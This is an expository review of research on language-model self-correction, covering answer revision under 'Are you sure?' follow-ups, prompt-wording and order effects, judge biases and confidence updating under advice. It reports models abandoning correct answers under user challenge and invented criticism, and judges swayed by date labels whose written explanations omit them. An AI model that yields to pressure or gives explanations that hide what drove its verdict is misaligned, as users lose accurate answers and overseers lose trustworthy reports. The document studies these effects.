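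It is less clear that the effort explanation applies to models. People satisfice to save themselves trouble, but a model has no wish to finish early. Still, the amount of computation it uses can vary, and DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement with reasoning switched on looks a little like the effect of more careful thought. However, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that models' beliefs before and after written reasoning were highly correlated, and that the reasoning often justified the belief the documents had already produced. Acquiescence may carry over more easily, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and raters may reward agreement.

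Models also have a source of order effects that people lack. Most language models use a *causal mask*, which, as MIT News explains, lets each word draw only on the words before it. When a model reads two answers, its internal representation of the second can take the first into account, but its representation of the first contains nothing about the second. A person with a card can reread the top line after reading the bottom one. A model can do something similar only by writing about the first answer later in its reasoning.

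*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that primacy, anchoring and dependence on order follow mathematically from this mask. In its two experiments, with 464 people in total, primacy grew when people had more to hold in working memory, and people with a larger working memory showed less bias (a correlation of −0.38). The parallel is suggestive, but similar behaviour can have different causes, and a shortage of memory differs from a rule about which words can draw on which. The mask also can't fully explain how models behave, since Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the later position and DeepSeek-V4 showed hardly any preference. Training can evidently offset or outweigh the mask's effect.

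The same work proves that removing order effects exactly takes computation that grows with the factorial of the number of items, which is the number of ways to arrange them. Ten pieces of evidence have 3,628,800 possible orders, but two answers have only two, so a selector can read them in both orders.

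## When a model is asked to reconsider, does the second answer replace a better first one?

A second answer does sometimes replace a better first one, and how often depends heavily on the task. When a model can check its answers mechanically, it changes almost none of its correct answers to wrong ones on review. But if the questions are far beyond its ability, it can change most of the few it got right. In many of these experiments, the software keeps whatever the model wrote last, whether or not the model prefers later answers. The changes therefore aren't necessarily evidence of the recency effect that belief-adjustment theory predicts for step-by-step judgement, even though they resemble it.

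In the best-known early experiment, *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user challenged the answers of ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. Those models are long out of date, and a challenge from a user adds social pressure to the request to think again. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a control in which Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the same 500 maths questions nine times with no challenge in between. Its accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. With follow-up prompts, accuracy declined over the turns, and even the least damaging prompt lowered it by about 5%. Answering again therefore did much less harm than the prompts. However, these are accuracy totals, which could hide equal numbers of corrected answers and new errors.

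### Twenty-nine models on three tasks

Zhang's 2026 study of open-weight models is the broadest. It used the reading and arithmetic questions described earlier, along with Corr2Cause, a test of whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

Most of these losses were small. Of the 20 falls in reading, 12 were under one percentage point, and only three of the 10 in arithmetic exceeded one point. The task mattered more than the model for five Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. After review, all five improved on arithmetic, by between 1.6 and 6.5 points, and got worse on reading, by between 0.1 and 3 points. This may be because a model can work through the steps of a calculation again, while a yes-or-no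 question about a short passage offers little to recompute.

Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on arithmetic, reported earlier, may partly reflect how its answers were scored. The model repaired 381 answers and spoiled 44, but its initial accuracy was only 17.4%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.6% for the same model on questions from the same set. Zhang's software marks an answer wrong if it cannot read it, so for some of the 381 repairs, the model may have had the right number the first time but only printed it in a readable form the second time.

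Qwen3-Coder-30B's gain on causal inference, from 56.1% to 83.7%, may also have come from something other than corrected reasoning. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. A model could improve its score a great deal by switching to that answer more often during review. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on reading, which is worse than tossing a coin. Unreadable second answers are a more likely cause than the model changing its answer to most of the questions.

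The rule for accepting a second answer can greatly affect accuracy. In a separate check on arithmetic, Zhang compared the usual rule, which replaces the first answer only after a valid CHANGE verdict, with taking whatever new answer the second reply contained. Accuracy was 48.6% under the usual rule and 26.8% under the alternative for Olmo-3.1-32B, and 37.1% and 0% for Qwen2.5-32B. Much of the gap comes from replies in the wrong format, but a system that always took the latest answer would have passed those failures on to its users.

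### Deciding in advance whether to revise

If a review corrects some answers and spoils others on the same task, it might be better to review only some of them. Zhang tested this with a *gate*, a small statistical model that uses signs from the first answer to determine whether to ask for a second. These signs include the probability the language model gave its own words, how far its chosen answer was ahead of the alternatives, the length of the reply and whether the software could find a final answer in it. Zhang trained the gate on questions with known answers, so that it could learn which signs went with helpful changes and which with harmful ones. In use, the gate doesn't have access to the correct answer. It runs before the second answer is generated, so skipping a review can also save computation.

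A gate has to beat two simple policies, keeping every first answer and accepting every revision. With *N* questions, its advantage in accuracy is

over keeping everything: (recoveries let through − harms let through) / *N*,

over revising everything: (harms blocked − recoveries blocked) / *N*.

A gate can pass the first test and fail the second if it blocks too many good revisions.

The gate worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on reading. Accuracy was 80.8% for the first answers, 72.3% for the revised ones, and 86.0% with the gate. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected a wrong answer and 106 that made a correct answer wrong. If those counts come from the same run as the accuracies, reviewing every answer must have made at least 554 correct answers wrong, so the gate blocked at least 448 of those changes. The model could make useful corrections, and the signs in its first answers were enough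 to identify many of the questions where a review would help.

In other cases, the gate did worse than accepting every revision. On causal inference, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% with the gate but would have scored 83.7% if every revision had been accepted. On the same task, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 71.3% with the gate, compared with 77.8% for always revising. The gate beat both simple policies for 19 of the 25 models with a gate result on reading, but for only 5 of 28 on arithmetic and 5 of 25 on causal inference. Even on reading, the median gain over the first answers was half a percentage point. Zhang also tested a procedure that chose one of the three policies for each model and task, but in 10 of 82 cases its choice was less accurate than the first answers.

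Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, and the state of the records justifies that. The saved files don't show which version of the gate produced every result, or whether the test questions were always separate from the training questions. Zhang could recompute the before-and-after counts from raw records for only two of the 82 combinations. One was Phi-4-reasoning-plus on arithmetic, with 27 recoveries and 31 harms, but 650 of its first replies and 546 of its second replies hit a length limit before the model finished reasoning. An older set of plots shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from 35.5% to 8.3% on arithmetic, while the main table shows it rising slightly to 36.1%. The gate's exact advantage depends on these figures, but the broad finding that revision both repairs and spoils answers doesn't depend on any one of them.

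### Finding faults in correct answers

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, had five models answer college-level materials science questions, look for problems in their answers and then revise them. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which reasons at length before replying. Overall, the review worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 points in accuracy. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the first answers were right, so the review spoiled about 10% of the right answers (the harm rate) and corrected about 14% of the wrong ones (the recovery rate). At that starting accuracy and harm rate, the recovery rate would have had to reach 20% to break even.

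In 69.6% of the harmful changes, the model criticised a correct solution for a nonexistent fault and then "repaired" it. In another 8.7%, it needlessly changed the rounding or precision. The losses were largest on easy questions (2.6 points) and smallest on hard ones (1.1 points), as the break-even condition would suggest.

Spotting an error and fixing it are only loosely connected. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave three older models their own wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. When asked whether the solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% as wrong, but when asked to check and correct them, it fixed only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised just 10% and fixed 29%, so it must have fixed many errors by solving the problem again. The experiment used no correct solutions, so it can't show how often either model would have called a correct solution wrong. GPT-3.5's 82% might reflect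 an ability to detect errors or just a tendency to call solutions wrong.

The same work reports an *accuracy-correction paradox*, in which the most accurate model fixes the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Newer results conflict, depending on the task.

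### Where a second look helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of review. The study tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported the shares of answers that were right both times, wrong both times, changed from right to wrong, and changed from wrong to right. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one is easy. The other tasks in the table are multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which contains difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. The harm and recovery rates are calculated from the published shares.

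| Model | Task | Correct at first | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Extra Hard | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Extra Hard | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | +1.2 |
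| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |

On SAT the review behaves as one would hope. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about three quarters of its errors without losing a single correct answer, and no model in the study spoiled more than 2.1% of the whole set. There is no sign of the accuracy-correction paradox here either, since Gemini started highest and repaired everything. (On the open-ended Extra Hard questions the paradox does appear: Gemini fixed 9% of its errors, compared with 15% for the much weaker Mistral Large.)

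Net gains can be misleading. In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 2.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam but lost more than three quarters of the answers it had right. Its rates are fairly close to those of a model that guessed afresh each time with an 11% chance of success, which would lose 89% of its correct answers and recover 11% of its wrong ones. Most of Haiku's original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which the review replaced with other guesses.

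The effect of reconsidering depends on the procedure as well as the task. In Tie and colleagues' results, averaged over several models, having the model write and answer its own checking questions raised accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from 86.5% to 92.2%. Reflexion, another review method, lowered it to 67.6% when run without the external tools it was designed for. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder tasks, the checking-question method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. At those rates, a model gains accuracy overall if it starts below about 84%. DeepSeek-V3, which already scored highly, gained very little from any method.

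Other gains in the literature depend on information that an ordinary review doesn't have. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, a test of reasoning with newly invented rules, reported that self-correction raised the accuracy of 16 models by 10.36% on average. But their prompt told the model "Your answer is incorrect, please check your answer and provide a correct one", and they counted corrections only among problems the model had not yet solved. The first-round correction rate was highest, at 44%, on a category made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, where being told that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. The experiment measures how often models fix answers they are told are wrong, and it doesn't measure how often they replace correct answers with wrong ones.

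Models can also catch errors without being asked. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the first model continue as if it had written the error. In one case, the inserted error set overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B used that figure, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated. It still solved 43.1% of grade-school arithmetic problems after such an insertion, compared with 96.4% without one. Two of the smallest models solved about 10%. DeepSeek's R1 solved 89.3%, close to its 96.4% without an insertion.

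These results show that a model doesn't always stick to what it wrote earlier, but planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Many planted errors contradict a number in the question, whereas a model's own mistakes often come from misreading the question. As in *KOR-Bench*, every case contains an error, so a model isn't penalized for being overcritical.

### Training models to correct themselves

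R1's result suggests that training can improve self-correction considerably. Its developers used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. In this case, the reward was for answers that a program can verify. This training makes phrases such as "wait, let me check" more common. Silver and colleagues found similar phrases in models without the training, and conclude that it amplifies an existing ability. The ability can depend on a familiar style. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the disturbed problems when it continued its own opening, but only 24.0% when it continued another model's. R1 did almost equally well with both.

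Zhang describes two methods that train a model to review its own answers. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several turns, and S²R rewards both the final result and the steps of checking. Because such training changes the reviewer, the losses in Zhang's own experiments, which used a fixed review procedure, are weak evidence of how well a model trained this way could do. Zhang's panel did include reasoning models, but comparing them with other models doesn't isolate the effect of training, because they differ in many other ways.

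The comparison by Tie and colleagues is also hard to interpret because it uses one baseline for four different models, which mixes the effect of training with differences between the models. The baseline scored 56.8% on arithmetic, while SuperCorrect, a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained on corrections, scored 84.3% and a Llama 2 model trained by another method scored 41.2%. A fair test would compare each model's harm and recovery before and after training.

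### A preference for the later answer, or unreliable reconsideration?

Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 20. It will get about 90 right. If it then answers everything again with no memory of the first attempt, about 5 of the 90 right answers will become wrong and 5 of the 10 wrong ones will become right. The harm rate is about 6% and the recovery rate is about 50%, even though the model neither detects errors nor prefers one attempt to the other. If the second answer is another draw of the same quality, the numbers of harms and recoveries should be about equal, although the two rates can be very different.

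The 31 harms and 27 recoveries of Phi-4-reasoning-plus are what redrawing the answers would produce. The 342 harms and 233 recoveries in *MatSciBench* are too unequal for that, so something in the review made the second answers worse. The cause is probably the step that requires the model to look for problems, since most of the harmful changes followed from problems the model invented. This effect comes from the request and would lower accuracy even in a model with no preference for the later answer.

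A model that blindly preferred its later answer would instead abandon right and wrong answers equally often. Yes-or-no questions allow a direct check, because every switch turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. On causal inference, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B switched 3% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the rates given earlier for Llama-3.1-70B on reading show a similar gap. The pattern also holds in *MatSciBench*, where the models changed about 10% of their right answers and nearly 40% of their wrong ones, counting changes from one wrong answer to another. These gaps rule out a blind preference in these cases, but they don't prove that the models recognised their errors. As in the coin-tossing example, wrong answers tend to be the uncertain ones, and uncertain answers change easily.

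In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in free-form and multiple-choice versions, then asked them to review their answers up to five times. Free-form answers changed often, mostly for the better in the first rounds and increasingly for the worse later. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, even when they were wrong. A general recency effect should have appeared in both forms. But multiple choice doesn't guarantee stability. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 38% harm rate on the Extra Hard questions.

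Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best candidate for a model that really prefers its newer answer. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Stav and colleagues found that Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns when asked to revise, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It replaced clues so regularly that the choice can hardly have depended on the quality of each clue. However, the other four models scored higher after review, and Haiku was much more selective on SAT. Haiku could prefer the latest clue, or it could be treating a request to revise as an instruction to write something new, and a live review can't distinguish between these explanations.

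## How far does the wording of the request decide the outcome?

Rewording a review request can greatly change the outcome, even when the first answers are the same. On one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 changed 149 correct answers to wrong ones when told to find problems, and 11 when asked to verify. But a review request is also the newest text in the prompt, so its position could matter as well as its meaning. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) conclude that self-correction fails because models are biased towards the review request and away from the original question, and they link this bias to recency.

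### "Are you sure?" on 3,270 questions

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues asked each model 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ at temperature 0. After every answer, right or wrong, they wrote, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Their template demands a one-word reply and omits the passage that normally comes with each question, so the models had to answer from memory. In their example, a model first agrees that humans are a kind of animal, then denies it after the follow-up.

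The version published in 2025 adds two DeepSeek models. The recovery rates below are calculated from the published accuracies and harm rates.

| Model | Correct at first | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 7.9% | 23% | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 11.3% | 29% | −4.9 |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 13.2% | 37% | −4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 28.5% | 60% | −9.2 |
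| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 34.0% | 52% | −12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 58.8% | 68% | −20.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B changed about 61% of its answers and ended at 49.2% correct. It changed wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, which is close to the blind switching that the previous section ruled out for other models. GPT-4o was more selective, but it started with so many right answers that its changes still lowered its accuracy.

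Uncertainty alone can't explain all of this switching. Over ten rounds of the same request, GPT-3.5 changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times, whereas a model that tossed a coin in every round would do that on at most 17% of the questions.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also tested longer tasks, where the wording is harder to keep neutral. In a simulated household, GPT-4o first completed about 35% of the chores, then failed 76.6% of those on a second attempt. The researchers had removed a line telling the model that it had been unsuccessful, but the request still asked for a new plan with actions "that you should have taken" and gave a forgotten step as an example. In a reading task, the model correctly gave "Lester" as the first name of a man's father. Asked for a new plan, it noted that this answer was correct but proposed a fuller one, then answered "Lester Ben 'Benny' Binion", which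 is more than a first name.

### Deleting parts of the prompt

To see what the second answer depended on, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues deleted parts of the prompt and measured the effect. Suppose the prompt contains the question, the first answer and the review request, and the model now answers "No". The researchers record the logarithm of the probability it gave to "No". They then blank out one piece, run the model again, and record the log-probability of the same "No". The contribution of that piece is

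log-probability with the full prompt − log-probability without the piece.

A piece of the prompt can be a single token or a whole passage. If "No" has a probability of 0.8 with the full prompt and 0.4 without the request, the request contributes ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or 0.69. If blanking out the question lowers the probability only to 0.7, the question contributes 0.13. The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, although its text treats positive contributions as support for the answer.

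When a model overturned a correct answer, the request most often contributed the most. When the model kept its answer, the words of the question mattered more. In one case where GPT-4o overturned its answer, every token in the request supported the new answer, compared with 4 of the 10 tokens in the question. In a case where it kept its answer, 4 of the 9 tokens in the request and 10 of the 11 in the question supported that answer. The first answer never contributed the most when the model kept it, so the researchers conclude that models don't rely on their earlier success.

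I would expect the request to come out on top whatever its position, though.

Deleting the request removes its position, its hint of doubt and its instruction to answer again all at once. Nothing else in the conversation gives the model a reason to change its answer, so a change becomes less likely. Counting only the largest contribution also leaves out the others, so the first answer could affect the outcome every time and still score zero.

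The link to recency is also weak because "Are you sure?" contains no answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tend to repeat answers that appear near the end of a prompt. Here the latest answer in the prompt is the model's own first one, so this kind of recency would favour keeping it.

### Comparing "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong"

The same study examined the internal workings of three Llama models for signs that the request implies an error. These models process text through successive layers, each of which adjusts a representation of the text. A *tuned lens* is a small trained translator that converts the representation at one layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point. Subtracting the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one shows which answer the model favors at each layer.

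In the published examples, the model's lean towards the right answer grew in the later layers when it first answered, but wavered around zero after it was asked "Are you sure?" The internal answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% during the review, compared with 8.3% during the first answer.

The researchers then replaced "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." and compared the probabilities in Llama-3-8B from layer 15 upwards. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. The divergence averaged 0.0186 between the two requests, and 0.1074 between "Are you sure?" and the first answer. They infer that asking the model if it is sure may have much the same effect as telling it that it is wrong.

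The trace for "Are you sure?" may resemble that for "You are wrong." because the model takes both as hints of error, plausibly since people often ask "Are you sure?" when they have doubts. The resemblance may also come from the structure of the conversation, because both prompts include an earlier answer and a short follow-up message, and the first-answer prompt has neither. A follow-up such as "You are right. Please repeat your answer." would have been a useful control. If its trace also resembled that of "You are wrong.", the structure of the conversation would explain the similarity.

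### Separating position from meaning

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues repeated the question after the review request, which changes what comes last but keeps the hint of doubt. They also *fine-tuned* the models, meaning they trained them a little further on examples. The table gives harm rates followed by recovery rates. The recovery rates are again calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Request alone | Question repeated | After fine-tuning |
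|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.3% / 29% | 6.0% / 29% | 0% / 25% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.0% / 52% | 23.1% / 39% | 0% / 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% / 68% | 52.8% / 64% | 0% / 2% |

With GPT-4o, repeating the question nearly halved the harm rate and left the recovery rate about the same, so the model became better at telling which answers to change instead of just changing fewer. This is the study's best evidence that the question's position matters, but it isn't conclusive, because a repeated question may also prompt the model to answer afresh instead of responding to the doubt. Placing the second copy before "Are you sure?" would have tested this. For Llama, most of the harm remained even with the question at the end, so position can explain only a small part of its switching.

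The researchers fine-tuned Llama on four examples and the GPT models on ten. They took each example from a case where the model had overturned a correct answer, and rewrote the second answer so that it stayed correct. The harm rate fell to zero, but the recovery rates of GPT-3.5 and Llama also fell almost to zero. These two models had mostly learned to keep their answers. GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its errors. The examples contained hardly any new knowledge, which suggests that much of the original switching was a habit triggered by this kind of request.

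### Five instructions with the same first answers

In 2026, Zhang tested five instructions on BoolQ questions, varying the wording but keeping the request in the same place. The neutral instruction told the model to check for consistency and change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two "stay" instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other. Two "switch" instructions encouraged it to change its answer if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five required a single yes or no at the end.

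All five wordings of the request lowered mean accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Zhang also measured the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer before and after the review, and this probability often fell.

Zhang's default instruction, the neutral one, somewhat favors the first answer because it reads "Let's quickly double-check the reasoning above," and then "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." The "stay" instructions did worse, even though a model that followed them strictly would have changed very little. The averages have no error bars, so small differences between instructions may be due to chance.

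Llama-3.1-8B's loss on BoolQ varied greatly with the overall procedure. In Zhang's main results, its score fell one point, from 83.9% to 82.9%. In the experiment by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, it fell 20.4 points on a BoolQ set of the same size. Zhang's procedure used a different request and also supplied the passage, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone.

Zhang's requests also differed between tasks. In a conservative version for arithmetic, Zhang told the model to "Act as a verifier, not a fresh solver" and to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. For causal inference, Zhang told the model to correct its answer if the premise did not justify it. Some of the apparent differences between tasks in the previous section may therefore be due to the wording of the requests.

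### Can a neutral request rescue self-correction?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier self-correction failures came largely from leading requests. They compared three requests, all at temperature 0. The leading one, taken from Huang and colleagues, told the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. The intermediate one asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where the logic was wrong. The neutral one asked the model to verify whether its response was "the most appropriate answer to the question" and to justify its verdict.

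One question was where you can find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". With the neutral request, it kept "field". The table shows the results for all 1,221 common-sense questions, 927 of which GPT-3.5 initially answered correctly.

| Request | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Accuracy after |
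|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 149 | 32 | 43 | 66.3% |
| Intermediate | 57 | 16 | 39 | 72.6% |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | 17 | 76.0% |

Liu and colleagues offer a simple model of the damage. Suppose a leading request makes a model switch an extra share *g* of its answers at random. If it starts with accuracy *p* on questions with *k* options, it loses *gp* of its correct answers. Only one in *k* − 1 of the switches away from wrong answers lands on the right one, so

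change in accuracy = *g*(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) − *gp*.

The predicted change in accuracy is negative whenever the model starts out better than guessing. With 76% accuracy, five options and 10% extra switches, the predicted loss is about 7 percentage points.

The counts fit this model well. The leading request, which told GPT-3.5 to find problems, produced 184 more switches than the neutral one. It added 138 switches away from right answers (about 15% of them) and 46 away from wrong answers (about 16%), so the extra switches were almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

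The neutral request prevented this damage but corrected few answers. On these questions, GPT-3.5 gained one correct answer overall. Across all six tests, the four main models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Much of GPT-3.5's gain came from one set of 100 questions, where it rose from 31 to 47 correct. These results support the conclusion that a neutral request makes a review much less harmful and sometimes slightly useful, but not that models have a universal ability to self-correct.

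A leading request can also improve accuracy more than a neutral one. On questions about logic and physics, a Mistral model's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.5% with the leading request but only to 44.9% with the neutral one. The model had fewer right answers to lose, so extra switching did less harm, which is consistent with the break-even condition.

Experimenters also can't easily tell in advance which requests are neutral. Liu and colleagues advise avoiding negative and positive phrases, and even the words "correct" and "incorrect". Zhang, Qiu and colleagues followed this advice when they chose "Are you sure?", and GPT-3.5 still overturned a third of its correct answers. In the 2025 version of their work, five published requests all led to the same findings. Removing such words doesn't guarantee neutrality, so an experimenter has to measure a request's effect on the model being tested.

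### Words that steer a comparison

A request can also favour a particular verdict. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems that compare amounts for two people, such as hours worked or money spent. The model had to answer "more", "less" or "equal". They varied whether the question's framing included one of these words, and whether the framing came at the start or end of the prompt. They tested six models in May 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

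Without a cue word in the prompt, the models tested rarely chose "equal" when it was wrong. When the prompt contained "equal", they made this mistake up to 94% of the time. Including "more" or "less" also made models more likely to choose that word. The larger models were generally less affected, with error rates at or below 55% except when the prompt used "equal" indirectly.

This experiment varied position and wording separately, which the "Are you sure?" study did not. The effect of moving the framing from the start to the end varied by model, but the word itself generally mattered more than its position. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect, and free-form reasoning worked better than a fixed format. Some of the measured effect may instead come from a mismatch between questions and scored answers. One sample question is about whether the first person spent more,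 but the scored answer describes the second person, so a model could answer the question as worded and still be marked wrong.

The models were giving first answers to arithmetic problems, not judging their own work. The result still matters for review requests, because "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer is less accurate?" should lead a model to prefer the same answer. *FramingQA* (2026) provides questions that can test for such effects in law, medicine, finance and robotics. The questions name either the correct answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms. This can separate the effect of naming an answer from the effect of what the sentence asserts about it, much as survey researchers reverse a statement to detect acquiescence.

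### Wording effects in model judges

Small changes in wording can change a judge's verdict even when they don't favour an answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, with 20 trials each, under two prompts meant to be equivalent. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Switching prompts affected how often the judges contradicted themselves and, for several questions, which verdict won the majority. Inconsistency grew most on questions that were already borderline, as the additive model would predict. The step-by-step instructions may have contributed, so phrasing alone may not explain the result.

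A review prompt usually also labels the answers, for instance as "previous" or "revised". *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) has judges score a text with no background information, with a note that it is a revision, or with a note that also gives the attempt number and an earlier score. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of calling the text a revision, which a live review can't do.

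*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested age labels by marking one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then exchanging the labels. Judges shifted towards whichever response carried the newer date. This preference is for the label, regardless of the response's position, so it would look like a preference for the answer itself in a swap test that moves the label along with the answer. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the dates. Two models acknowledged them more openly, but exchanging the labels still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 percentage points.

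## When does a model hold on to its first answer?

In a Google DeepMind experiment, a model that could see its first answer changed it only when a later message disagreed with it. A simple preference for whatever came last would not explain this, because it would put the first answer at risk every time the conversation continued. When a message did disagree, the model gave it far too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies and tried to find their causes.

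### Showing or hiding the first answer

The researchers asked language models which of two figures was a city's latitude, for instance whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They did most of the work on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model that got about 76% of such questions right. After it answered, they repeated the question in a second prompt that showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. They also told the model that another language model had answered the question. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser and chose its answers to suit each condition. Finally, they told Gemma that it could change its answer. They ran each of 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations of these conditions.

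Experimenters can't make a person forget an answer they have just given, but they can remove a model's first answer from the prompt, so that the model has no access to it. The hidden condition therefore shows how often the model would have answered differently anyway, much like the independent subsample in a reinterview survey. The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
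|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
| All conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% can be calculated from the other figures, because the three kinds of advice count equally in the total. It reflects chance and small changes in the prompt, and it disappeared when Gemma could see its first answer.

Keeping the answer in that case does no harm by itself, since a fresh attempt of the same quality would be right about as often. But displaying the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is harder to defend because the display contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to "a" and "b", rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. People also tend to think better of an option after choosing it, which psychologists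 call *choice-supportive bias*.

### How far should advice move a model?

Bayes' rule gives the right change in confidence when the adviser's accuracy is known. Suppose a model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is correct, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. So

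confidence in b after the advice = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%.

Confidence should fall by 17 points, and the model should still answer b. If the adviser had agreed, the same calculation would give 0.56 / 0.62, or 90%, a rise of 10 points.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would leave confidence in b at 37%, so the model would wrongly switch to a. A rise 1.10 times the correct size would bring confidence in b to 91%, which is almost right.

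Some of this asymmetry comes from measuring confidence as a probability, because a model that starts at 80% has much more room to fall than to rise. On the log-odds scale, advice that is right 70% of the time should move confidence by 0.85 in either direction. If the advice instead moved confidence by 2.0 in both directions, the fall in probability would be 2.7 times too large and the rise only 1.6 times too large. Gemma's 1.10 is lower than 1.6, so opposing advice did have more influence, but comparing 2.58 with 1.10 exaggerates the difference.

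A simple recency effect doesn't explain this pattern, because agreeing and opposing advice came at the same point in the prompt. The experiment never placed the advice before the first answer, though, so recency may still have made the advice more influential.

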